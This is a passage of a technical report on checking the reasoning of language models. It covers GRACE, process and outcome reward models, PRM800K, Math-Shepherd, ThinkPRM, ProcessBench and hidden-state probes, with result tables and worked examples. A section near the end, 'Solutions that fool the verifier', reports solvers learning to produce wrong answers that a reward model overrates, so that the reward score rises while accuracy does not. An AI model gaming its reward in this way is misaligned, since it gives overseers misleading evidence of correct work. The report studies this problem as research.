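GRACE then has to find the wrong step, which is difficult when the two solutions have different numbers of steps. One GSM8K problem that Khalifa and colleagues print shows how it works. Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, Aaron has 5 more than half of Raymond's, and Raymond has 40. How many does Siobhan have? The reference solution has three steps and a wrong solution has two:

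| Reference solution | Wrong solution | What GRACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Raymond's: 40 ÷ 2 = 20 | (no such step) | Adds the reference step to the correct beginning |
| Aaron's: 20 + 5 = 25 | Aaron's: 40 + 5 = 45 | Compares 25 with 45 and records a wrong step |
| Siobhan's: 25 − 2 = 23 | Siobhan's: 45 − 2 = 43 | Nothing, because it has already stopped |

To line up the rows, GRACE uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align genetic sequences. It turns each step into a vector and charges 1 minus the similarity of the two vectors for pairing two steps, and a fixed amount for leaving a step unpaired. Suppose that leaving a step out costs 0.4, the two steps about Aaron have a similarity of 0.8, and the two about Siobhan have 0.9. The alignment in the table then costs 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the similarity between "40 + 5 = 45" and "40 ÷ 2 = 20" is 0.6, pairing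 those two and leaving out the reference step about Aaron would cost 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the algorithm prefers the alignment in the table. (The similarities and the cost of a gap are invented. The real algorithm also makes very similar pairs free.)

GRACE then compares the numbers after the equals signs row by row. At the first mismatch, it stores a training example with four parts: the question, the correct beginning "40 ÷ 2 = 20", the right next step "20 + 5 = 25" and the wrong next step "40 + 5 = 45". It stops there because steps after a mistake are hard to label. For example, "45 − 2 = 43" is correct arithmetic but starts from a wrong number.

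The procedure is clever, but some of its labels are questionable. In the example, the model forgot to halve 40, but the stored beginning already includes the halving, so the discriminator learns from an easier case than the one the model got wrong. GRACE also counts a step in the failed solution as wrong if it has no counterpart in the reference solution, even when the step is true. A harmless restatement of the question could therefore be labelled a mistake.

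### Training the discriminator and choosing steps

The discriminator is the encoder of FLAN-T5-Large, a Google language model from 2022. It reads the question, the solution so far and a proposed next step $s$, and gives the step a score $D(s)$ between −1 and 1. Training minimises the sum, over all the stored examples, of

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - [D(s^+) - D(s^-)]\},$$

where $s^+$ is the right step and $s^-$ the wrong one. If they score 0.3 and −0.2, the gap is 0.5 and so is the loss. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect.

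The loss is therefore lower when the discriminator scores the right step above the wrong one after the same beginning. With FLAN-T5-Large solving the problems, GRACE reached 38.2 per cent accuracy on GSM8K development questions with this loss and 37.6 per cent with another loss that compares pairs. Accuracy was 16.8 per cent when the discriminator instead learned to label each step separately as correct or incorrect.

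GRACE uses the discriminator during generation. The model proposes 10 or 20 versions of the next step, and GRACE keeps the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\beta)\log p(s) + \beta D(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the step and $\beta$, between 0.5 and 0.8 depending on the task, sets the discriminator's influence. It repeats this until the solution is complete.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7, and the model gives the wrong step "40 + 5 = 45" a probability of 0.6 and the right step "20 + 5 = 25" a probability of 0.05. If the discriminator scores them −0.8 and 0.8, their totals are −0.71 and −0.34, so the right step is chosen. If the right step's probability had been 0.01, its total would have been −0.82, and the wrong step would have been chosen. At this $\beta$, the discriminator can't make up the difference if the right step is more than about 100 times less likely than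 the wrong one. It also can't choose a step that the model never proposes.

### How well GRACE worked in 2023

The main tests used FLAN-T5-Large, fine-tuned on each task, and LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model given six worked examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Method | FLAN-T5-Large, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
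| Plain vote | 33.3 | 20.7 | 78.9 |
| Best sample, chosen by a solution-level verifier | 20.5 | 9.6 | 46.4 |
| GRACE, one solution | 34.3 | 16.2 | 84.9 |
| GRACE, plain vote | 36.3 | 30.9 | 94.6 |

Combined with a vote, GRACE beats the ordinary vote by 3.0, 10.2 and 15.7 points, but it uses much more computing. On LLaMA-7B, both votes use 20 finished solutions. GRACE generates ten versions of every step, so its 20 solutions require generating about as much text as 200 ordinary ones. More samples would have raised the ordinary vote's score somewhat, though probably not by 10 points.

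Comparing a single GRACE solution with the plain vote is a stricter test, because the single solution uses only about half as much generated text. GRACE scores 1.0 point higher than the vote with FLAN-T5-Large, 4.5 points lower with LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, and 6.0 points higher on MultiArith. Steering the steps therefore beat voting in two of these three cases, but it was not a general replacement for it.

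GRACE depends on the model generating at least some good steps. On puzzles about people swapping objects, it raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 29.3 to 33.9 per cent, which is still about the rate of random guessing. On the coin-flip puzzles, it raised the same model's accuracy from 62.7 to 77.7 per cent.

The solution-level verifier in the table did worse than the model's single greedy solution, even though it used the same encoder as the discriminator and picked the best of 20 or 40 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that the problem was its training examples, because solutions with the right final answer were labelled correct even when their reasoning was invalid. When they used only reference solutions as correct examples, the verifier improved but still lost to the plain vote. On a fourth set, MathQA-Gain, which contains problems about profit and loss, the original verifier scored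 83.7 per cent, close to GRACE's 84.1 per cent.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether GRACE improves the reasoning behind right answers. They took 200 GSM8K questions that both greedy decoding and GRACE had answered correctly, and an annotator checked each solution for a major mistake. The share with a mistake fell from 9.0 per cent (18 solutions) with greedy decoding to 5.0 per cent (10 solutions) with GRACE. If the two groups are treated as independent, a simple test gives a difference this large by chance about one time in eight. When GPT-3.5-turbo checked about 300 solutions per method, the drop was smaller, from 7.0 to 5.2 per cent. GRACE probably does reduce such mistakes, but the evidence for the size of the effect is weak.

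A user without reference solutions depends most on how well the discriminator works on a task it was not trained for. With a discriminator trained on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 7 per cent on MultiArith and by 8 per cent on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. GRACE still beat greedy decoding in both cases. But a discriminator trained on SVAMP lowered MultiArith accuracy by 26.6 per cent. SVAMP has only 432 training questions, compared with 6,400 for GSM8K, and they are easier. All three transfers are between sets of school arithmetic, so they give little indication of how well a discriminator would work on customer questions.

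### Later work on aligning steps

GRACE pairs each step with at most one reference step, which is a problem when a model combines two steps. Suppose the model correctly writes "Aaron has 40 ÷ 2 + 5 = 25 jewels". If GRACE pairs this with "40 ÷ 2 = 20", it marks the step wrong because 25 is not 20. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) found that about 20 per cent of the steps it labelled needed comparison with more than one other step. In its method, a language model reads the solution and the reference, explains which steps correspond, and labels each step. These labels matched human ones 87.5 per cent of the time on GSM8K, compared with 75.6 per cent for an older method that compares single steps. The paper did not test GRACE's alignment, and it took the older method's figure from another paper.

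In their test with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a plain vote over 20 solutions scored 74.9 per cent. Weighting the vote with a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right raised this to 79.8, and a verifier trained on the step labels reached 80.3. The reference solutions therefore added only half a point to the gain from gold answers alone. So the solution-level verifier's failure in the GRACE experiments probably reflects that particular verifier and its small models more than a weakness of scoring whole solutions.

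### The risk of steering with an imperfect verifier

A bad verifier score affects only one answer when the verifier scores finished answers, but it can send the whole solution in the wrong direction when the verifier steers generation. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues measured this in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (November 2026), using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to score the steps. The averages below cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

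| Method | MATH | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 70.6 | 47.9 |
| Plain vote, 25 solutions | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5 | 59.4 |
| Search for the highest step scores | 77.4 | 46.0 |
| Fadeeva and colleagues' method | 81.1 | 63.1 |

The search keeps only the partial solutions with the highest step scores. On MATH, whose problems were familiar from the reward model's training, this scored almost 7 points higher than a single solution. Averaged over all five benchmarks, it was slightly worse than a single solution, and on science questions it was 11 points worse. A wider search did even worse on the less familiar benchmarks, because it had more chances to find a wrong step with a mistakenly high score.

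Their own method relies less heavily on the scores. It proposes a step and accepts it with a probability that depends on the step's score and on a second network's estimate of whether the solution can still succeed. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among them. Using only the step scores, without the second network, the method still reached 61.8 per cent, compared with 46.0 for the search. Adding a vote among the search's finished solutions raised the search's result to 57.0, so voting accounts for much of the difference but not all.

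GRACE also takes the highest-scoring step each time, but its formula includes the model's own probability, which should limit the damage. The drop from SVAMP to MultiArith may be a smaller case of the same problem. For a user whose questions differ from the training questions, using the verifier to weight a vote would be safer than using it to choose each step.

The company would also have difficulty using GRACE because its 1,000 answers already exist. It could run the discriminator over each step of each answer and take, say, the lowest score, but Khalifa and colleagues did not test this. The discriminator learned only to compare two steps that follow the same correct beginning, so its scores may not be comparable between questions, and they have no clear meaning once a solution has gone wrong. Ye and Durrett's calibrator suits the company's task better because it ranks finished answers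 to different questions.

### What the two methods need from people

Both methods need training, as Xie and colleagues wrote, but neither needs people to grade the model's reasoning. The table shows what each one uses.

| | Calibrator | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained part | 2 weights, or 15 numbers | A network of 340 million parameters |
| Training questions with gold answers | 32 to 128 | 245 to 6,400 per task |
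| Reference solutions | None | One per training question |
| Written explanations in the prompt | 6 to 32 | None for the discriminator |
| Human judgements of the model's reasoning | For analysis only | For evaluation only |

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the reference solutions for every GRACE task except GSM8K and MathQA-Gain. Khalifa and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each question, discarded those that didn't reach the gold answer, and chose one of the rest at random. This method doesn't require anyone to check the reasoning, so a few reference solutions may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But a user with gold answers and access to a capable model can produce reference solutions without paying anyone to write them. ThinkPRM, a later verifier by Khalifa and others, does use human step labels to filter its training data, according to Rizvi and colleagues.

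Ye and Durrett still relied on people in two small ways. They wrote the explanations in the HotpotQA prompts themselves and took those for E-SNLI from the dataset's annotators. They also marked the HotpotQA answers right or wrong by hand, because a program that compares words would reject "United States" when the gold answer is "US". The company would face the same problem with its older batch of questions. The answers in that batch are a sentence or two long, so even with a gold answer for every question, a person or another model would have to decide which ones match.

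## Training a reward model on human judgements of each step

Some verifiers depend on people grading a model's reasoning. Annotators mark individual steps in the model's solutions as right or wrong, and a process reward model learns to predict their marks. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether solutions reach the right answer.

### Learning from final answers alone

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K is the standard outcome reward model. Training it requires only gold answers. After every token of a solution, it predicts whether the solution will be right, and the prediction at the last token can serve as the score. A version that judged only the finished solution learned faster but performed worse in the end. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting throughout makes the verifier follow the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

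With the full training set, the verifier improved results about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. With few training questions, it gave no benefit. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. To Cobbe and colleagues, this suggested that the verifier often relies on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

### Marking the first mistake

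In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected human labels for the same kind of problem. Annotators saw the question, the reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled right, and the mistake and all later steps were labelled wrong, so one judgement per solution gave about six labels.

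The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly from annotators who often disagreed with others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The table shows the results when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions per question and each reward model weighted the vote. The last column includes only solutions with correct final answers.

| Method | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
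|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the outcome reward model. The process reward model started from the outcome model's weights, so its results reflect both kinds of label. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent is too small to interpret, because the 3.5 per cent figure would fall to 0.5 if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 6.5 if one rater were enough.

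The outcome model did well partly because it had learned to judge individual steps. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

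They also tested abstention, which is what the company needs. Holding back the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest process scores cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. The reward model had trained on questions of the same kind, so the company shouldn't expect as large a gain on questions unlike those in its older batch.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Their 800,000 step labels, released as PRM800K, cover solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

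Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions. They then marked each step positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase, which produced about 95 per cent of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

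The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. The reward model must be mistaken about at least one step of such a solution, so labelling its steps is informative. In a simulation where a large reward model stood in for the labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Identifying wrong answers required gold answers, so PRM800K relied on those as well as on human judgement.

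### From step scores to a solution score

The process reward model reads the solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts that step's label. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to step $i$ being right, the probability that the first mistake is at step $j$ is

$$P(\text{first mistake at } j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{i<j}p_i.$$

Training raises this probability for the position the labeller marked. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual objective in the same way. For a solution with no mistake, training raises the product of all the $p_i$. At test time, Lightman and colleagues use that product as the solution's score and count neutral steps as correct.

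For example, if three steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the chance that the whole solution is right is 0.51, and the chance that the third step is the first mistake is 0.34. Another rule scores the solution by its worst step, here 0.6. The two rules can rank solutions differently. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, whereas three steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7 have a product of 0.69 and a minimum of 0.7. The product favours shorter solutions, but this made little difference in the tests. All four combinations of product or minimum, with neutral steps counted as right or wrong, scored between 77.4 and 78.2 per cent.

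The next table shows the percentage of problems each method solved when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and 100 per problem on recent American exams.

| Method | MATH | AP Calculus | AP Chemistry | AP Physics | AMC 10/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 69.6 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 49.1 |
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 53.2 |

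On MATH, the process reward model solved 29 more of the 500 test problems than the outcome model. This is not a clean comparison because the models had different training data, and the outcome model had about ten times as many solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, using the large process reward model to label the same solutions in different ways. Training on step labels still gave better results at every amount of data, even when the whole-solution labels also came from the large model, which detected right answers with bad reasoning.

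The outcome model scored lower than the plain vote on all three AP exams, while the process reward model scored higher than the vote on all four exams, though each exam had only 45 to 84 questions. Step labels seem to have made the verifier more robust to new questions, at least within school and competition science and mathematics.

### Estimating step labels by finishing the solution

Paying people to read 75,000 solutions is beyond most users, and a program can estimate step labels from gold answers instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a step, have a language model finish it $N$ times, and count how many of the continuations (often called rollouts) reach the gold answer:

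$$\text{value of the step} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the gold answer}}{N}.$$

Suppose a solution to Beth's cookie problem begins "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". If 6 of 8 continuations end in the right answer, the step has a value of 6/8 = 0.75. Another solution begins "4 + 2 = 6". Seven of its 8 continuations build on the error and fail, but one stops there and answers 6, which happens to be right, so this step has a value of 1/8 = 0.125. Wang, Li and colleagues also define a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both steps get a hard label of 1, although the second is wrong. They trained with hard labels because these fit an ordinary language-model pipeline, and found little difference in results between the two kinds of label.

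They checked the labels against human ones on 160 GSM8K steps. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations, the hard labels matched the human labels 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. The training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model writing eight continuations, so they were probably less accurate.

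The resulting reward model still worked well. When it chose among Llama-2-70B's 256 solutions to each MATH problem, 44.5 per cent of its choices were right, compared with 40.4 for an outcome reward model and 39.4 for a majority vote. With a stronger solver, DeepSeek-67B, the results were much closer, at 47.0, 45.3 and 45.4 per cent respectively. The reward model also did better than one trained on PRM800K. But Wang, Li and colleagues had four times as much data, and their training solutions came from models like the ones being tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

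The method takes a lot of computation. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, which would have required 21 million continuations, or about eight per step, if the solutions averaged six steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a binary search can reduce this number. If a wrong solution has 16 steps, the search tests the middle one first, then the middle of whichever half contains the first mistake, and keeps halving until it finds the mistake, which takes about four tests instead of 16.

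According to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), training on continuation-based labels amounts to training a value model, which predicts eventual success. This is slightly different from predicting whether a step is correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem can get a value of zero because the model never goes on to solve it, and a wrong step can get a high value if the model tends to correct it.

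### Step rewards without step labels

It is also possible to skip step labels, even estimated ones. *SCAN* (2025) describes work that trains only on whole-solution labels and uses the trained language model itself as the reward model. A common version compares the trained model $\pi$ with the original model $\pi_0$ and gives step $i$ the reward

$$r_i = \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step } i}\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)},$$

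where $\beta$ is a constant and each probability depends on the text so far. Training makes the sum over all steps high for right solutions and low for wrong ones. If it halves the probability of a step's text, that step's reward is $-0.69\beta$. Nothing in the training says which step was at fault, so the model has to work this out by comparing many solutions.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares such substitutes with supervised models. At finding the wrong step, the paper's method beat a supervised process reward model trained in the same setup by 9.2 per cent, but a Qwen model with large-scale step supervision performed best overall. A reward model trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very poorly.

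### Verifiers that reason in text

The reward models described so far output a number directly. A newer kind writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. The probability of the word "correct" in the verdict can serve as a score.

A user can prompt an ordinary reasoning model to check each step of a solution, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found this unreliable. Changing a few words of the instructions shifted results by up to 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

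Their verifier, ThinkPRM, fixes most of this with a little training. QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They then trained reasoning models on these examples. Training the largest model took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The examples contain about 8,000 human step labels, roughly 1 per cent of PRM800K.

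On ProcessBench, which tests how well verifiers find mistakes, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than verifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels. It also beat a verifier trained on all of PRM800K by 8 per cent on graduate-level science questions and 4.5 per cent on programming problems, although it was trained only on mathematics. So a reasoning model needs few step labels to become a good verifier. However, ThinkPRM also learned from the reasoning of a capable larger model, which is a further source of supervision for anyone who doesn't already have such a model. ThinkPRM uses about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for each check, while an ordinary process reward model scores all the steps in a single pass.

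Similar verifiers can be trained on other labels. *StepWiser* (2025) trains one on labels estimated from continuations, and *ScalePRM* (2025) uses more computation on verification instead of gold answers. The 7-billion-parameter verifier in *GenPRM* (2025), trained on 23,000 examples and given extra computation at test time, outperformed an ordinary process reward model ten times its size. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some recent work takes step labels from formal verification tools, which works only for problems that those tools can express.

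### Finding the mistake in mathematics

Choosing the best of many solutions tests only indirectly whether a verifier judges individual steps correctly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly with 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first mistake, if any. A verifier must identify that step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and $b$ is its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that approves nearly everything might get $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.95$, which gives an F1 of only 0.18. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100.

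| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had no training for the task but did far better than any specialised reward model in the comparison. Current models are much stronger, so a user who can afford to have one read every answer may have little reason to train a process reward model for mathematics.

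The large gap between the top two rows seems to contradict Math-Shepherd's win over PRM800K. Part of the gap may come from the different base models, but *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found human labels best on ProcessBench. Labels from a language-model judge came second, and labels estimated from continuations came last despite having the most data. When the reward models were used to pick among sampled solutions, those trained on the model judge's labels and on human labels scored almost the same, averaging 65.3 and 64.9 per cent over seven benchmarks. Human labels therefore seem to matter more for locating errors than for choosing answers.

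Among ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, the experts found a mistake in 3.5 per cent on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. Labels based on final answers are therefore much less reliable evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems. This affects outcome reward models and continuation-based labels. It also affects hidden-state scores tested against final answers, if the user cares about the reasoning as well as the result.

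The experts' labels in ProcessBench have limits too. Three people with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more did so if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of solutions because no three of the five agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 96 per cent of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 48 per cent of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

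### Judging steps outside mathematics

The REVEAL dataset is closer to the company's situation. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 answers to general-knowledge questions, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators judged facts and logic separately. For example, one answer says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the two figures, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

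Five people judged each answer, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18 per cent of the answers they collected because no three annotators agreed on some step. Of the remaining 1,002 answers, only 200 were correct throughout. The verifiers they tested, which included GPT-3 and PaLM 2, performed worst on logical steps. Those models are old, but better ones can't remove the disagreement between people. If the company paid for step labels on its customer questions, it should expect many unclear cases and would need several annotators per answer.

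### Solutions that fool the verifier

Choosing among more whole solutions gives a reward model more chances to overrate a wrong one, as with a search over single steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until their verifier was choosing from about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, 7-billion-parameter reward models got worse as the number of solutions grew, while 70-billion-parameter ones kept improving. A small reward model judging a large model's solutions did worse than a plain vote among them.

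The problem is more serious when the score is used to train the solver, because the solver can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with their process reward model. Before that training, choosing solutions by reward scored 37.3 per cent on MATH, compared with 35.1 for a plain vote. Afterwards, choosing by reward scored 41.1 and the vote scored 42.3. They concluded that the reward model was too weak for the improved solver. The solver may also have learned to write wrong solutions that the reward model rates highly.

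In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model to maximise its score from a process reward model. The score rose, but the share of right answers stayed flat. They also found that process scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on harder problems, where many right solutions scored low. To address this, they train on gold answers whenever some sampled solutions are right and others wrong, and use the process reward model only when every solution fails. In that case, their method compares steps from solutions to the same question, so a habit that raises all their scores equally is not rewarded.

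### How many labelled solutions are enough

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled solutions guarantee a reliable verifier. Suppose training picks from a finite set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect, and every training solution carries a correct label for its first mistake. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

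solutions are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any verifier that fits all of them will be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new solutions from the same source. The reason is that a verifier with a higher error rate has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of fitting all $m$ solutions by luck, and multiplying by $|H|$ covers every candidate.

With 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, $m$ is about 340 for a million candidates and only about 610 for a trillion. But a network of 340 million parameters, the size of GRACE's discriminator, has so many possible settings that, at 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives an $m$ of about 75 billion solutions. In practice, far fewer are enough, so ThinkPRM's 1,000 filtered examples are a more useful guide than the formula.

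The guarantee also fails if someone keeps revising a solution until the verifier accepts it. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5 per cent of faulty solutions, and each attempt is independent. After 20 faulty attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 64 per cent. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most questions accepts no faulty solution, however many it checks. If it only has to accept a few listed reference solutions per question, the number of training questions still grows with the logarithm of $|H|$. If it has to accept most of the many possible correct solutions, but is trained on just one per question, the number can grow in proportion to $|H|$. With a million candidate verifiers, that means about a million questions instead of a few hundred.

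## Training a small probe on the model's own hidden states

A small probe can be trained to judge answers from hidden states, which CoE also uses, with correctness labels computed from gold answers, as in an outcome reward model. Label-free scores instead apply a fixed formula to the hidden states, and most trained verifiers learn from labels but take only text as input. The probes range from a few thousand to a few million parameters.

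### The procedure

1. Collect questions with gold answers and have the model answer each one, usually several times.
2. Compare each final answer with the gold answer and label it right or wrong.
3. Save the hidden states the model produced, at chosen tokens and layers.
4. Choose a layer by trying several on questions set aside for the purpose.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden states.
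6. Test it on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The test is only fair if the attempts at each question are all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognising questions from its training data. Choosing which layer to probe by the test results also makes the probe look better than it is.

The simplest classifier needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states that go with right answers and those that go with wrong ones, and call the difference between the two averages $w$. With $\mu$ for the point halfway between them, a new hidden state $h$ gets the score

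$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Suppose the average hidden state is (2,2) for right answers and (0,2) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2,0) and the midpoint is (1,2). A hidden state of (2.5,0) scores 1.5, and (0,5) scores −1. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, because its average was the same for right and wrong answers.

The company could follow these steps with its older batch of questions if it can read the hidden states of the model it uses and has a person or another model mark the answers.

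### LiLaVe: decision trees on the last few tokens

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built LiLaVe mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and mathematics. They took 1,000 training questions per benchmark and sampled about five answers to each, with different amounts of randomness. They kept the hidden states of each answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, which gave 80 vectors per answer. Each vector became a separate training example with the same label as its answer, for a total of about 400,000 examples per benchmark.

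The classifier is XGBoost, a standard program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It uses each of the 80 vectors to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and LiLaVe averages the estimates.

Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe with two outcome reward models that read text. Both are themselves based on Llama-3.1-8B, and each was trained on over 250,000 solutions by another model, either Mistral-7B or DeepSeekMath. The table gives each verifier's AUROC. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with the details changed, and its "p2" version adds two clauses to each problem.

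| Benchmark | Model's self-rating | Token probabilities | Reward model, Mistral data | Reward model, DeepSeek data | LiLaVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Linear equations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

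LiLaVe averages 0.86, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the two reward models. That is an impressive result for a classifier that trains in 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. But LiLaVe was trained on Llama's own answers to questions like those in the test, and the reward models were trained on other models' answers. Piotrowski and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the 5,000 answers used to train LiLaVe, so it is hard to separate the benefit of hidden states from that of well-matched training data.

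LiLaVe can also fail when it has too few correct answers to learn from. Its AUROC was 0.53 on MATH with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that solved only about 5 per cent of the problems.

LiLaVe worked best for choosing among sampled answers when its scores were used to weight a vote. The weighted vote beat the plain vote on all four benchmarks tested, though only slightly on the two versions of GSM-Symbolic. Picking the single highest-scoring answer did worse than the plain vote once there were many samples. Some text-reading reward models have the same problem.

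The score can also help decide when to use more computation. Piotrowski and colleagues generated one answer and took a vote among further samples only if that answer's score was low, which gave better accuracy than plain voting when computation was limited. They also told the model that its solution was wrong and asked for a new one. Doing this for every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model abandoned many right answers. Doing it only for low-scoring answers raised accuracy, substantially on two of the benchmarks.

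### A linear reward model

Jizhou Guo, who co-wrote the internal-consistency paper with Xie, later worked on a method that does learn from labels. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, call it SWIFT. It uses every token and every layer. For each token $t$, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector $h_t$ and computes two numbers from it, a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$:

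$$r_t = u\cdot h_t + b, \qquad g_t = \sigma(v\cdot h_t + c), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

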